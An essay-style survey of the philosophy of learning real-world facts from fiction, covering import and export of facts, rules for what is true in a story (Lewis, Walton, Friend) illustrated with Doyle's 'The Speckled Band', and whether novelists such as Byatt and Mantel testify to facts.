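# When It Is Rational to Learn Real Facts from Fiction

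## What it means to learn a fact from a story

Learning from fiction is a topic in the philosophy of literature and in epistemology, the theory of knowledge. It concerns what readers can learn about the real world from stories with invented characters and events. *Fiction as a defeater* (2025), by the philosopher Andreas Stokke, gives the example of a reader of Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, who may learn that ordinary people in nineteenth-century Russia drank tea from glasses rather than cups. This is a background claim, meaning a claim about the story's real setting (places, institutions, history, science) rather than about invented characters and events, such as the student Raskolnikov and the murder he commits.

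Three questions are easy to confuse: what is true in the novel, what the reader comes to believe about Russia, and what the reader is entitled to believe about Russia.

A claim is true in a story when it holds in the world the story describes, whether or not it holds in reality. Kendall Walton, in *Morals in Fiction and Fictional Morality* (1994), calls such claims "fictional", a technical use of the word that does not imply falsehood. In *Crime and Punishment*, it is fictional in this sense both that Raskolnikov is a murderer and that Russians drink tea from glasses. Walton, whose book *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990) is a starting point for much of the debate, originally held that what is true in a story is, roughly, what its readers are to imagine. By 2015, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Imaginative Resistance*, he had weakened this view and held that a prescription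 to imagine something is necessary but not sufficient for its truth in the story. On either view, the fact that Russians drink tea from glasses in the novel does not establish that they do so in reality.

What readers come to believe from a story is a question for psychology. Stacie Friend's *Fiction, Belief and Understanding* (2023), published in the proceedings of the European Society for Aesthetics, describes readers as sorting the accurate parts of a story from the invented ones, mostly without noticing. Readers of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* do not come away believing in ghosts, but they may well come away believing that many people who escaped slavery ended up in Cincinnati. This sorting can fail. *The Trade between Fiction and Reality* (Huemer, Molinari and Petrolini, 2022) uses the term "smuggling" for cases in which stereotypes and attitudes pass from a story into a reader's outlook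 without the reader ever deciding to accept them.

A reader is entitled to a belief when the evidence about the claim and its source justifies holding it. Friend (2014) argues in *Believing in Stories* that readers should be careful about what they believe from fiction, because fictional texts mix truths with falsehoods and hardly anyone checks them for accuracy. The paper adds that, according to various psychological studies, readers are not careful. Friend (2023) argues that a reader who has good reason to treat a work as accurate about some domain, such as geography, has a default justification for believing what the work conveys about it, unless something counts against doing so.

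### Import and export

Philosophers say that readers import a fact when they assume that something true in reality is also true in a story, and export one when they come to believe that something true in the story is also true in reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates both with an imaginary realist novel, *Doctors*, set in a San Francisco hospital. Its readers import the laws of physics, the weather of Northern California and ordinary social norms, which the author doesn't have to state. They may export the fact that Graves' disease, a thyroid disorder, can appear as inflammation of the eyes.

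The terms are usually credited to Tamar Szabó Gendler, who used them to address a different problem. Gendler (2000), in *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance*, asked why readers who happily imagine talking mice balk at a story in which killing a baby girl is right. Gendler's answer was that they are unwilling to imagine it, not unable, because they feel that the story's author wants them to export a way of looking at the real world. So export came into the discussion as something readers have reason to resist.

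The ideas predate the terms for them, and García-Carpintero (2016), in *Recent Debates on Learning from Fiction*, traces the ideas to David Lewis's essay "Truth in Fiction" (1978). Lewis suggested that author and readers may have an understanding that what is true in the story will match what the author believes on general questions, if not on particulars. Walton's 1990 book gave a related rule its usual name, the Reality Principle. Huemer and colleagues restate Walton's account in terms of import, but Walton puts it more plainly in his 1994 essay, where he says that readers should take a story's world to be "as much like the real world as possible" except where the work itself indicates a difference.

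That essay also discusses export, the move from fiction to beliefs about the real world, though it doesn't use the term. People expect a historical novel to get events right, at least in outline, and may complain when it does not. Walton adds that advertisers and propagandists know that getting people to imagine believing a factual claim can nudge them toward believing it. Walton also mentions avoiding an inaccurate historical novel before a history examination, for fear of muddling what one knows.

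Following Gendler, García-Carpintero treats import and export as two sides of one coin, an image that helps only up to a point. The rule for import is that if something is true in reality, and the work does not exclude it, then it is true in the story. Export needs the converse, which that rule does not guarantee. Every general fact about Russia could hold in *Crime and Punishment* and Raskolnikov would still be an invention. To export the detail about the tea glasses, the reader needs an extra premise, roughly that the author took this part of the setting from life and got it right. Realist genres make that premise plausible, so García-Carpintero confines this kind of inference to genres such as the historical novel and the film biography.

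### The clearinghouse and the factory

Gendler distinguishes two ways of exporting. When a narrative works as a clearinghouse, the reader takes out what the storyteller "intentionally and consciously imported" and adds it to what they know, much as they would add something a person had told them. When a narrative works as a factory, the reader takes out something whose truth becomes apparent from thinking the story through, much as an engineer learns from a model. Readers of *Doctors* learn the facts about Graves' disease through the clearinghouse. They learn through the factory that workplace romances can get too complicated. The book doesn't have to state this, because readers see it by following what happens.

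A belief gained through the clearinghouse depends on the author's knowledge. If Dostoevsky knew nothing about Russian tea, the reader's belief about it is unsupported. A belief gained through the factory depends instead on the reader's own experience, as Lewis had also described. People who have lived in the world for a while have plenty of evidence they have never used. A story in which some claim is obviously true leads them to wonder whether it is true in reality, and sometimes, Lewis wrote, "to ask the question is to know the answer". The author's expertise hardly matters here, so long as the reader's experience supports the claim. Readers cannot learn about tea glasses or the date of a battle this way, because ordinary experience does not contain the evidence.

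Gendler's wording limits the clearinghouse to facts the author knowingly put in the story, but many exportable facts were not included knowingly. Anna Ichino and Gregory Currie, in a 2017 paper that Friend discusses, point to a sentence in *Anna Karenina* in which Anna looks out of the window and sees Alexey ringing the front doorbell. A reader can learn from it that there were doorbells in nineteenth-century Russia, although Tolstoy presumably took them for granted and wasn't trying to inform anyone about them. Friend adds a passage from Min Jin Lee's *Pachinko*, set in Osaka in 1933, in which Japanese strangers smile politely at a Korean man until his accent reveals that he is Korean. The man is invented, so no sentence about him reports a fact, but readers can still infer that Japanese people at the time held certain hostile stereotypes about Koreans.

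Ichino and Currie's remedy is to drop the requirement that the author tell the reader anything. Readers treat the text as a sign of what the author believes, and they have some confidence that the author is right. *Learning from Fiction* (Currie, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) gives the everyday example of someone who sees a person pick up an umbrella on the way out of the house and concludes that it is raining. The person with the umbrella has told the observer nothing, but the conclusion is only as reliable as that person's knowledge of the weather. The tea glasses are probably a similar case. If so, the reader relies on Dostoevsky to have been reliable about tea, not to have wanted to teach people about it.

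### Knowledge, justification and defeat

A reader who picks up a true belief from a story does not necessarily know it, because knowledge requires more than true belief. A horoscope may happen to be right, as Currie and colleagues note, but someone who believes it still does not know that what it says is true. One thing that person lacks is justification, or good grounds for the belief. A traveler who has checked the timetable, for example, is justified in believing that the train leaves at nine.

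A belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. In an example of Stokke's, Sue hates her boss, makes up a story that the boss moved funds illegally, and tells it to Bob, who has no reason to distrust her. By coincidence, the boss did move the funds. Bob's belief is true and justified, but he does not know it, because Sue would have told him the same story about an honest boss. Much recent work therefore holds that knowledge must come from a reliable process, one that gets things right by more than luck. A novelist who invents a detail that turns out to be true is also right only by luck. Bob was still entitled to believe Sue, since entitlement requires less than knowledge does.

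Testimony is learning something because someone tells you, as when a passer-by says that the museum closes at five. Recognizing from a caller's accent that they are Australian is not testimony, because you rely on the sound of the voice and not on what the caller says. Most philosophers require an outright assertion, but a broader view also counts what a speaker merely conveys. On the broader view, someone who is asked about a colleague's new book and replies "I like the cover" has testified to not liking the book.

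A defeater is a consideration that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. Stokke takes the case of someone who learned at school that Julius Caesar's assassination happened in 44 BCE:

- A newspaper report of new evidence for 43 BCE would be a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the belief false.
- Doubts about the history teacher's competence would be an undercutting defeater. They attack the support for the belief and leave open whether the date is right.

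Defeaters can themselves be defeated. If a good encyclopedia also gives 44 BCE, the doubts about the teacher matter much less. Whether a defeater counts before the believer has heard of it is disputed. If it does, an unread newspaper report could already defeat the justification. Learning that a book is a novel gives nobody a reason to think that Russians drank tea from cups, so the undercutting kind of defeater is the more relevant one for stories. Stokke argues that a statement's appearance in a work of fiction is by default an undercutting defeater for believing it.

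### Literary cognitivism

Literary cognitivism is the view that literary fiction can give readers knowledge of the real world. The label often also covers a second claim, that teaching us something contributes to literature's value as art. *The Two-Fold Cognitive Value of Fiction's Imaginative Aspect*, which defends cognitivism, defines the position as both claims together, so an opponent may reject either one.

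In 1992, Jerome Stolnitz disputed the claim about knowledge. He argued that the truths readers can extract from great works are banal, and that the lesson of Greek tragedy is "Pride goeth before a fall". If a work did suggest something more substantial, he argued, science would have to confirm it before anyone could claim to know it. More moderate critics, such as Peter Lamarque, dispute the claim about value. According to Huemer and colleagues, the moderate position is that readers may occasionally learn from literature, but that this is at best a collateral benefit because literary works exist to realize aesthetic values.

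Those objections mostly concern life lessons. Background claims are dismissed more quickly, often by cognitivists. Melville filled *Moby-Dick* with information about whales, but *The Two-Fold Cognitive Value of Fiction's Imaginative Aspect* says it would be "most disappointing" if such information were all people meant by the cognitive value of literature. The paper adds that readers usually recognize such facts as facts by drawing on what they already know of the world. This need not mean they already know the fact in question, which would leave them nothing to learn. A reader who knows nothing about the crockery of Dostoevsky's Russia may still know that he was Russian and wrote realistically about the Russia of his day, and that general knowledge can support a new belief about the crockery.

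Friend thinks the dismissal is wrong for another reason. Philosophers have neglected facts because they were looking for a value that only fiction has, and because facts seemed trivial. But a reader cannot understand why Sethe kills her daughter in *Beloved* without understanding something of the horrors of slavery, and nobody gains real insight from a novel that radically misrepresents its subject. This argument is about literary value as much as knowledge, but a novel can teach a fact without gaining literary value. A reader may know about the tea glasses thanks to Dostoevsky, and the novel may be no better for it.

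Even if we accept the claim about knowledge, we still have to work out which beliefs qualify, and the answer can differ within a single book. Currie and colleagues consider Hilary Mantel's *Bring Up the Bodies*, a novel about the fall of Anne Boleyn, the second wife of Henry VIII. A reader can reasonably learn from it that Boleyn died on the scaffold after a trial for treason, since historical novels by convention keep to the known major events. The belief that Boleyn was as malign as Mantel's character is much less secure, because the record of her motives is equivocal and Mantel asserts the historical novelist's right to speculate about them. What the reader knows about the author can also matter. Michael Crichton's *State of Fear* involves conspiracies among climate scientists, and, as Friend says, a reader aware that Crichton is unreliable about climate change should not export them.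 Whether export is reasonable therefore depends on features of the claim, the work and the reader.

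## Sherlock Holmes and the snake: what readers assume is true in a story

Before readers can learn a fact from a story, they have to work out what is true in it, and authors leave most of that unstated. Arthur Conan Doyle never says that Sherlock Holmes has two nostrils, or that Holmes's rooms in Baker Street are closer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo Station. Lewis took both to be true in the Holmes stories, and few readers would disagree. Philosophers have proposed several rules to explain how readers fill such gaps. These rules mostly give the same answers unless the author gets a fact wrong, as Doyle did in one of the best-known Holmes stories.

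### The snake and the bell rope

In Doyle's *The Adventure of The Speckled Band* (1892), Julia Stoner dies in a locked bedroom at the country house of her stepfather, Dr. Roylott. Two years later her twin sister, Helen, has to sleep in the same bed, hears the low whistle that Julia had heard before she died, and goes to Holmes for help. Holmes notices a bell rope that rings no bell. It hangs from beside a ventilator that opens into Roylott's room and reaches down to the bed, which is clamped to the floor. Holmes and Watson wait in the dark until they hear a hiss, and Holmes lashes at the rope with a cane. Moments later they find Roylott dead in the next room with a snake around his head.

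Holmes calls the animal "a swamp adder" and "the deadliest snake in India". He later explains that Roylott put it through the ventilator at night, certain that it would "crawl down the rope and land on the bed". Roylott had also trained it, probably with milk, to come back when he whistled, so it would have had to climb the rope.

In 1970 the zoologist Carl Gans objected in *Scientific American* that the snake could not have climbed the bell rope. Gans, whom the website Futility Closet quotes in *Truth in Fiction* (2014), took the animal to be a Russell's viper, a real Indian snake. That viper is not a constrictor, so Gans reasoned that it could not use concertina movement, in which a snake anchors one part of its body and draws the rest along. He concluded that either the snake reached its victim by another route or Holmes had not solved the case. Lewis discussed the example in 1978, and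 philosophers have argued about it ever since.

Unlike Gans, Doyle never mentions Russell's viper, and no real snake is called a "swamp adder". The herpetologist Laurence Klauber, in *The Truth About the Speckled Band* (1948), a playful essay that pretends the Holmes stories are history, dismissed the Russell's viper theory as careless. An adult Russell's viper weighs four or five pounds and is brown with black-edged blotches, whereas Doyle's snake fits around a man's brow and is yellow with brownish speckles. Gans also has the snake climb up to its victim, but in Doyle's story it goes down to the bed and has to climb only afterwards. Klauber allowed that a snake might slide down a bell rope but denied that any snake could climb a loose one, because snakes climb by wedging their bodies into crannies and hooking them over bumps. So the zoological objection still applies if the snake is another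 species, but to its return rather than to the killing.

There is also a dispute about what Doyle's text establishes. Lewis wrote that the story "never quite says" that Holmes was right about the climb. Nils Franzén, in *Fictional truth* (2021), calls this inaccurate because Watson writes, "Such are the true facts of the death of Dr. Grimesby Roylott". But that line comes before Watson reports Holmes's account of the rope, and it is about Roylott's death, not Julia's. Watson also could not vouch for the rope as a witness, since he "saw nothing" when Holmes struck at it. So Lewis's wording stands. Franzén's second point, that Doyle heavily implies Holmes is right whether or not Watson confirms it, is harder to resist.

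### Rules for filling in a story

Marie-Laure Ryan, a literary theorist, named the principle of minimal departure in 1980. In Ryan's words, which *The plot thins*, an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, quotes, readers treat a story's world as "the closest possible to the world we know". As a formula:

- The world of a story is the world, among all those in which what the text establishes is true, that is closest to the world we know.

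Readers assume that a story's world matches the real one except where the text indicates otherwise. *Possible worlds*, a reference entry from the University of Hamburg, gives the example of a winged horse, which readers imagine as an ordinary horse in every respect except the wings. Even a fairy tale relies on many such assumptions. Ryan notes in *Gradual or Binary* that *Snow White* presupposes that apples are edible, poison kills people and blood is red.

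Lewis worked with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. For any story, Lewis considered the worlds in which someone tells that same story as known fact. This condition deals with an objection from the philosopher Saul Kripke. By an incredible coincidence, a real detective might have done everything Holmes does, and Doyle's stories would still be fiction. The actual world does not meet the condition, because Doyle was making the stories up. If we call the worlds that do meet it "telling worlds", Lewis's *Truth in fiction* (1978) offers these two analyses:

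- Analysis 1: a claim is true in a story if and only if some telling world where the claim holds is closer to the actual world than any telling world where it does not.
- Analysis 2: the same, except that we measure closeness from the worlds that fit what the author's community believed, and the claim has to pass the test from every one of them.

Readers following Analysis 1 fill in the story from the facts, and readers following Analysis 2 fill it in from what people generally believed where and when the author wrote. Lewis also considered a stricter rule, under which a claim has to hold in every telling world. That would suit readers who want only what the author put in the story, but it doesn't settle how many nostrils Holmes has. As García-Carpintero explains in *Truth in Fiction Reprised*, Lewis did not choose among these analyses, and thought each of them captured how some people talk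 about stories.

Walton's two rules drop the storyteller. They start from the primary truths of a story, the ones the text establishes directly, and derive the implied truths from them. If the primary truths are p1 to pn, then:

- Reality Principle: q is true in the story if and only if, were p1 to pn the case, q would be the case.
- Mutual Belief Principle: q is true in the story if and only if the author's community mutually believed that, were p1 to pn the case, q would be the case.

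A community mutually believes something when its members believe it and take one another to believe it. Readers using the Reality Principle ask what would happen if the story were true, while readers using the Mutual Belief Principle ask how the author's contemporaries would have answered that question. Walton endorsed neither as a general rule and called the Reality Principle "seriously inadequate".

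Friend, in *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds* (2017), proposes something more basic, the Reality Assumption:

- If something is true in reality, it is also true in the story, unless the work excludes it.

Ryan treats minimal departure, the Reality Principle and the Reality Assumption as much the same idea. For most stories they are, but they differ in the case of Doyle's snake.

| Rule | What fills the gap | Did the snake climb the rope? |
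|---|---|---|
| Minimal departure | What readers know about snakes | Depends on the reader |
| Analysis 1 | The facts about snakes | No, Holmes was wrong |
| Analysis 2 | What Doyle's contemporaries believed | Probably yes |
| Reality Principle | The facts about snakes | No, unless the climb is a primary truth |
| Mutual Belief Principle | What Doyle's contemporaries believed | Probably yes |
| Reality Assumption | The facts, minus any the work excludes | Yes, if the work excludes this one |

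Analysis 1 gives the most awkward answer, that Holmes was mistaken. In some telling worlds, swamp adders climb bell ropes and Holmes is right. In others, snakes are like real snakes, the adder got back to Roylott some other way, and Watson faithfully recorded Holmes's mistake. Under Analysis 1, the second kind of world determines what is true in the story, because a world with a mistaken detective differs less from ours than a world with different snakes. Lewis counted this against the analysis, since Holmes plainly does solve the case.

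Analysis 2 and the Mutual Belief Principle avoid the problem if Doyle's contemporaries believed that snakes could climb ropes. They probably did, since Klauber, writing half a century later, mentioned that many people thought snakes climbed by twining around things. If people in 1892 had no settled view, both rules leave the question open.

Minimal departure is relative to "the world we know", so how it applies depends on what the reader knows. A reader who knows nothing about snakes will see no departure and will believe Holmes. A herpetologist has to decide whether Doyle's text requires the snake to be special or only Holmes to be mistaken. Under the Reality Principle and the Reality Assumption, that choice arises for every reader, whether or not they know any zoology.

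### Dragons, zombies and a governess

Genre, unlike the snake, is a problem for rules that rely on beliefs as well as for rules that rely on facts. Lewis imagined a story about a creature called Scrulch, who has all the usual features of a dragon, though the author never mentions fire. Readers assume that Scrulch breathes fire. But no real animal does, and the author's community doesn't believe that any does, so neither kind of rule implies that Scrulch breathes fire.

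Lewis's later solution, in the *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983), was a wider game of make-believe, in which readers pretend to learn about dragons from many storytellers and combine these sources as a historian would. In the closest worlds where all these storytellers are telling honest history, Scrulch breathes fire. If Lewis is right, readers fill in stories partly from other stories. Anyone who wants to export therefore has reason for caution, because an unstated assumption that every reader shares may come only from earlier fiction.

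The philosopher Richard Woodward makes a similar point about zombies, which cannot run in traditional zombie films, though nobody in the films mentions it. It is neither a fact nor a common belief that the walking dead would be slow if they existed, so the example counts against both of Walton's rules. *The plot thins* gives the example of a horror story featuring a pale man with pointed teeth who avoids daylight and can't stand garlic. Readers take him for a vampire without being told. If they imported only facts, they would have to conclude that he had a medical condition such as anemia and unusual teeth.

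Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw*, in which a governess reports seeing ghosts, raises a different difficulty. Critics have long disagreed about whether the house is haunted or she is deluded. If a real governess reported this, she would be mistaken or lying, so the Reality Principle seems to settle the argument in favor of delusion. Currie objected in 1990 that nobody's interpretation of James should depend on whether they believe in ghosts.

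Franzén defends the Reality Principle against all of these examples, mainly by counting everything the author communicates as a primary truth, not just what the author states. People also communicate more than they state in ordinary conversation. If someone says that Watson has fifteen pounds in his pocket, listeners will understand that he has no more than fifteen. The two readings of *The Turn of the Screw* then differ over what James communicated. Readers who trust the governess take it as a primary truth that there are ghosts, while readers who don't trust her take only her reports as primary truths and use the Reality Principle to conclude that she is deluded.

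The same reasoning supports Holmes's solution. If Doyle communicates that Watson's account is reliable, the snake's climb is a primary truth, and snakes in the story can do things that real snakes cannot. Most people surely read the story this way.

The reply about zombies is less convincing. Franzén thinks that if there had been zombies, they would have been unable to run, and that anyone who disagrees will not assume this in the films either. But the only reason to believe this about zombies is having seen the films, so genre still determines what viewers assume. Franzén's fallback is that if genre conventions do settle what is true in a story, they belong among the primary truths.

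The defense works, but it makes the principle less useful. If the primary truths include everything the author communicates, along with genre conventions where needed, readers have to settle the hard cases before they can apply the principle. It is still useful for facts that the author could not have communicated. Franzén's example is Katerina Ivanovna in *Crime and Punishment*, who has consumption. Dostoevsky did not know that a bacterium causes the disease, because nobody discovered this until after he had written the novel. Yet if someone asked whether modern medicine could have treated her, the natural answer would be yes, which makes sense only if she has the disease that real people have. This is hard to explain with the Mutual Belief Principle, since nobody in Dostoevsky's community had any belief about the bacterium.

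Walton's opposing example is a yarn told in a society where everyone believes the earth is flat. Bold sailors go far out to sea, and the audience fears that they will fall off the edge. The teller doesn't mention the edge, since everybody takes it for granted. It seems wrong to insist that the earth in this story is round and the sailors are safe. Franzén answers that the teller has implied the edge, which makes it a primary truth. Without that implication, Franzén argues, there would be no reason to deny that the earth in the story is round.

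Some of these disagreements may be impossible to resolve as they stand. Critics complain that under the Reality Principle it could be true in the Holmes stories that Donald Trump wins the 2016 presidential election. Franzén sees nothing wrong with that, provided Trump would still have won if the stories had been true. García-Carpintero argues that such debates end in clashes of intuition unless the two sides first say what authors are doing when they write fiction. If authors are inviting readers to imagine certain things, we can ask whether imagining a particular fact is part of that invitation. Someone who wants to learn about Victorian England from Doyle does not need to settle the question about Trump.

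### Why departures stay local

Futility Closet raises a worry about the snake that is hard to answer with the Reality Principle. If vipers can climb ropes in Holmes's world but not in ours, it is unclear how readers can follow his reasoning about anything else. Earlier in the same story, Holmes sees fresh mud on Helen Stoner's left sleeve and infers that she rode beside the driver of a dog-cart, a light open carriage. Readers find this clever because they assume that mud behaves as it does in our world, but that assumption may be wrong if the story can change biology without notice.

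Friend begins the case for the Reality Assumption with a more extreme example, Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. In it, intelligent mice created the earth as a supercomputer, and a spaceship travels faster than light by passing through every point in every universe at once. Under the Reality Principle, readers ask what else would be true if all this were so. Nobody knows, because so much would be different that it would be rash to assume that human psychology would stay the same. Yet readers easily understand how Arthur Dent, the human hero, reacts to events, and they understand the aliens in much the same way.

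Friend's explanation is that readers begin with everything that is true in reality and give up only what the work excludes, rather than starting with the mice and the spaceship and building a universe around them. They give up facts about how planets form and about space travel, but keep facts about fear, embarrassment and irritation. In Doyle's story, readers likewise give up one fact about what snakes can do and keep the facts about mud.

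Friend cites experiments as evidence that readers start from reality. Weisberg and Goodstein (2009) had people read three short stories, from realistic to very unrealistic, and then asked whether various real facts unrelated to the plots held in them. For the realistic story, participants accepted about three quarters of the mathematical and scientific facts. For the other two, they accepted mathematical facts at the same rate, but only about half of the scientific ones. Even in the least realistic story, they accepted over a quarter of the facts about social conventions, such as that it is rude to pick one's nose.

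These results fit a default better than a rule without exceptions. If readers imported everything the work did not exclude, they should have accepted nearly all the facts in the realistic story, not three quarters of them. Friend could reply that readers' judgments do not settle what is true in a story. But the pattern shows that readers become more selective as a story becomes stranger, and that they keep the facts that seem least likely to vary.

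In another study that Friend describes, Graesser and colleagues (1998) used chapters from Alan Lightman's novel *Einstein's Dreams*, in which time runs backward, moves in a circle or stands still. Most readers could judge which inferences held in the story when those inferences relied on ordinary time. When the inferences relied on altered time, only readers with literary training did better than chance, so departing from reality takes effort even when the author openly asks for it.

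Friend doesn't think readers can start instead from the beliefs of the author's community, because those beliefs leave too much out. A reader who doesn't follow a reference in a novel about the Tudor court can look up what happened. Under a belief-based rule, the reader would have to find out what the author's contemporaries thought had happened, and most of them would have had no idea. The rule would also fill many old books with claims their authors never raised. If an author's society believed that slavery was just or that comets were omens, those things would be true even in stories that took no position on them. Friend accepts that readers sometimes need to know about such beliefs, but only where part of a work makes no sense without them.

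The Reality Assumption also counts a great many real-world facts as true in a story. For example, it implies that in Voltaire's *Candide* the Higgs boson gives particles their mass. *The plot thins* objects to such results, using Muriel Spark's novel *The Prime of Miss Jean Brodie*, set in Edinburgh in the 1930s. Facts about the effects of the First World War belong in the novel, but facts about Venezuela's oil exports do not. Fiction has many purposes, and importing facts can spoil some of them, as when someone reading a romance works out the couple's chances of divorce.

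Friend agrees that readers should ignore such facts, but not that the facts are false or missing in the story. If the question came up, denying that the Higgs boson exists in *Candide* would turn the book into a kind of science fiction. The two sides differ less than they seem to, since both think readers should ignore the boson when they read the book. Neither side thinks anybody could learn about Venezuelan oil from Muriel Spark's fiction.

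### What importing cannot teach

These rules about what is true in a story also limit what readers can learn from it. The argument for this is an inference from the rules, not one made by Lewis, Walton or Friend.

When a fact is true in a story only because readers import it from the real world, they may already know it. For example, someone who knows London can work out that Holmes lives nearer to Paddington than to Waterloo, but only by using what they already know of the city's geography. They put the fact into the story themselves, so they learn nothing by finding it there.

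If the reader did not know the fact, it can still be true in the story under the Reality Principle or the Reality Assumption, but the reader will not learn it by reading. A reader who has never been to London could finish every Holmes story without finding out which station is closer. A reader who knows no bacteriology will not discover the cause of tuberculosis in *Crime and Punishment*. They could look these things up, but then they would learn them from a map or a medical textbook. So readers learn nothing new through import, whether or not they already knew the fact.

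Gendler's factory is only a partial exception. The conclusion a reader draws there may be new, but the evidence for it is not.

Readers can therefore learn new facts about the setting only from what the author put in. Helen Stoner tells Holmes that she reached Leatherhead at twenty past six and took the first train to Waterloo. A reader who has never heard of Leatherhead can learn from this that trains ran from there to London in the 1880s. Doyle need not have meant to inform anyone, any more than Tolstoy did about doorbells, but the detail has to come from Doyle rather than the reader.

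But Doyle also put the swamp adder in the story, and he introduces it as confidently as the train. Both are true in the story, and the rules for import do not tell readers which is true in reality. Readers can spot a departure from reality only if they already know the facts. Gans noticed the problem with the snake because he was a zoologist, but the readers with the most to learn about snakes are the least likely to notice that Doyle has misled them.

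To accept what the story says about the train as fact, but not what it says about the snake, readers need some reason to trust Doyle about one and not the other, such as the understanding between author and audience that Lewis later described. For example, Doyle was writing in a London magazine for people who used those trains and might well have complained about a mistake, but few of them could have corrected him about Indian snakes.

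Under the Mutual Belief Principle, the beliefs of the author's community fill the gaps in a story, so a reader who exports what fills them takes on that community's beliefs, whether or not they are true. Such a reader would conclude from the yarn about the sailors that the earth is flat. If Doyle's contemporaries thought that snakes could climb ropes, a reader could understand "The Speckled Band" perfectly and still come away with a false belief about snakes. Under Analysis 1, by contrast, a reader who came away with that belief would also have misunderstood the story.

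Readers can sometimes learn facts about a community from its stories. If a yarn only makes sense if its audience feared the edge of the earth, the yarn is evidence that they did. This is real historical knowledge, but about people rather than the shape of the earth. To get from what people believed to how things were, the reader needs to know whether those people were in a position to be right. Russians in the 1860s were in an excellent position to know what they drank their tea from, while Londoners in the 1890s were in a much worse position to know about the snakes of India.

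## Wolf Hall and The Children's Book: whether a novel can tell us facts

Doyle was right about the trains and wrong about the snake, but a reader who knew nothing about either could not have told which detail was accurate. Novelists who research their settings make fewer such mistakes, though their readers still can't tell from the book alone which details are accurate. Philosophers disagree about whether those readers can take a novelist's word for a fact as they would take a historian's.

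Stokke approaches the question through two true statements. In the first, from *The Children's Book* (2009), A. S. Byatt writes that the Fabian Society, a British socialist organization, "branched out of the Fellowship of the New Life" in 1884. The second comes from the opening page of Hilary Mantel's *Wolf Hall* (2009), a novel about Thomas Cromwell, who became Henry VIII's chief minister. A man named Walter is kicking a boy lying on the ground and roars, "So now get up!" When the boy tries to crawl away, "his parent" asks whether he is an eel. A reader who knows that the boy is Cromwell will correctly conclude that Cromwell's father was named Walter.

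Only Byatt states the fact outright. In *Assertions in Literary Fiction*, Mikkonen (2009) distinguishes direct assertions, which would still work as the author's own claims outside the novel, from "literary assertions", which the author makes through the story. Byatt's sentence could appear unchanged in an encyclopedia, but Mantel's lines could not, because readers there would not understand the mention of the eel.

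### True, and not by luck

Stokke describes both statements as non-accidentally true, a term from the work of Gregory Currie and Kathleen Stock. A statement is non-accidentally true when it meets two conditions:

- If the events had been different, the author would have written something correspondingly different.
- If the same events had happened in otherwise different circumstances, the author would still have described them in the same way.

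If the Fabians had broken away in 1885, the historical evidence would have pointed to 1885, and Byatt would have written that instead. Her sentence would have stayed the same if Queen Victoria had been slightly taller, because the evidence about the Fabians would not have changed.

A careless novelist might pick 1884 because it sounds right. The resulting sentence could match Byatt's word for word and be just as true, but it would fail the first condition, because the novelist would have written 1884 whatever the Fabians had done. Readers cannot tell the two sentences apart, because they differ only in how the two novelists arrived at the date. So even though Byatt's sentence is non-accidentally true, a reader needs some reason to think she is a careful novelist to be entitled to believe it.

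### Whether novelists assert anything

One possible reason is that Byatt has told the reader so. When a friend tells you the date of a wedding, you can usually believe it without checking how they found out. If Byatt's sentence is testimony, perhaps her readers can do the same. Whether it is testimony depends on what novelists are doing when they write sentences and on what testimony requires, and both are disputed.

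People who assert something commit themselves to its truth. Katherine Mansfield's story "The Garden Party" opens with the sentence that the weather was ideal, and nobody would ask Mansfield how she knew. Philosophers call sentences like this fictive, and most deny that they are assertions. But Viebahn (2024) points out in *The poet affirmeth* that novels also contain sentences about the background to the story, and that authors often intend these to be historically accurate. Viebahn's example is a passage in Heather Morris's *The Tattooist of Auschwitz* about the rounding up of Jews in small towns to work for the Germans. The dispute is mainly about sentences like these.

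Currie and John Searle have defended the patchwork view, which says that novelists sometimes interrupt their storytelling to make plain assertions. Currie described a work of fiction as "a patchwork of truth and falsity, reliability and unreliability, fiction-making and assertion". On this view, Byatt tells her story, asserts a fact about the Fabians, and then returns to the story.

Stock holds a hybrid view, on which Byatt invites readers both to imagine that the split happened in 1884 and to believe it. One advantage of this view is that it explains why the date is true in the novel as well as in reality. Byatt's characters live in an England where the Fabians broke away that year, and if the sentence were only an assertion about the real world, we would need some other explanation of how it contributes to the story. Stock (2016), in *Learning from fiction and theories of fictional content*,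 emphasizes that the same passage can give readers justified beliefs and also help to determine what is true in the story.

A third group, which includes Stokke and Neri Marsili, holds that works of fiction, however accurate, contain no assertions. In *Fictions that don't tell the truth*, Marsili (2024) concludes that statements in fiction can mislead readers but are never lies.

The other dispute is the one between philosophers who think that testimony requires an assertion and those who also count what a speaker merely conveys. Stokke takes a version of the broader view from Jennifer Lackey. On Lackey's account, people testify when they reasonably intend to convey some information through the content of what they communicate, or when their audience reasonably takes them to be conveying it. Combining the two disputes gives six positions:

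| View of statements in fiction | If testimony requires assertion | If conveying information is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Patchwork: some are plain assertions | Novels can contain testimony | Novels can contain testimony |
| Hybrid: some are fictive and assertions too | Novels can contain testimony | Novels can contain testimony |
| No assertion | Novels contain no testimony | Novels can contain testimony |

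Only one of the six combinations rules out testimony in novels. Byatt's sentence is a good candidate for testimony under the other five. Mantel's passage is harder to count if testimony requires an assertion, because no sentence in it names Cromwell's father.

Viebahn instead proposes that novelists make assertions about their stories. On this view, Mansfield asserts that the weather is ideal in "The Garden Party", and Byatt asserts that in the world of *The Children's Book* the Fabians broke away in 1884. A background sentence differs from an ordinary fictive one only in that it concerns a part of the story that is meant to match reality. Even if this is right, readers who take Byatt's word for what happens in the novel still have to work out which parts of it match the real world.

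### Stock's case for taking a novelist's word

Stock thinks that readers can often work this out. *Only Imagine* (2017) defends extreme intentionalism, the view that what is true in a story is exactly what its author intended readers to imagine. Sometimes the author also intends readers to believe what they imagine. When readers recognize this intention and see that the author takes responsibility for the claim's truth, they are justified in believing it on the author's say-so.

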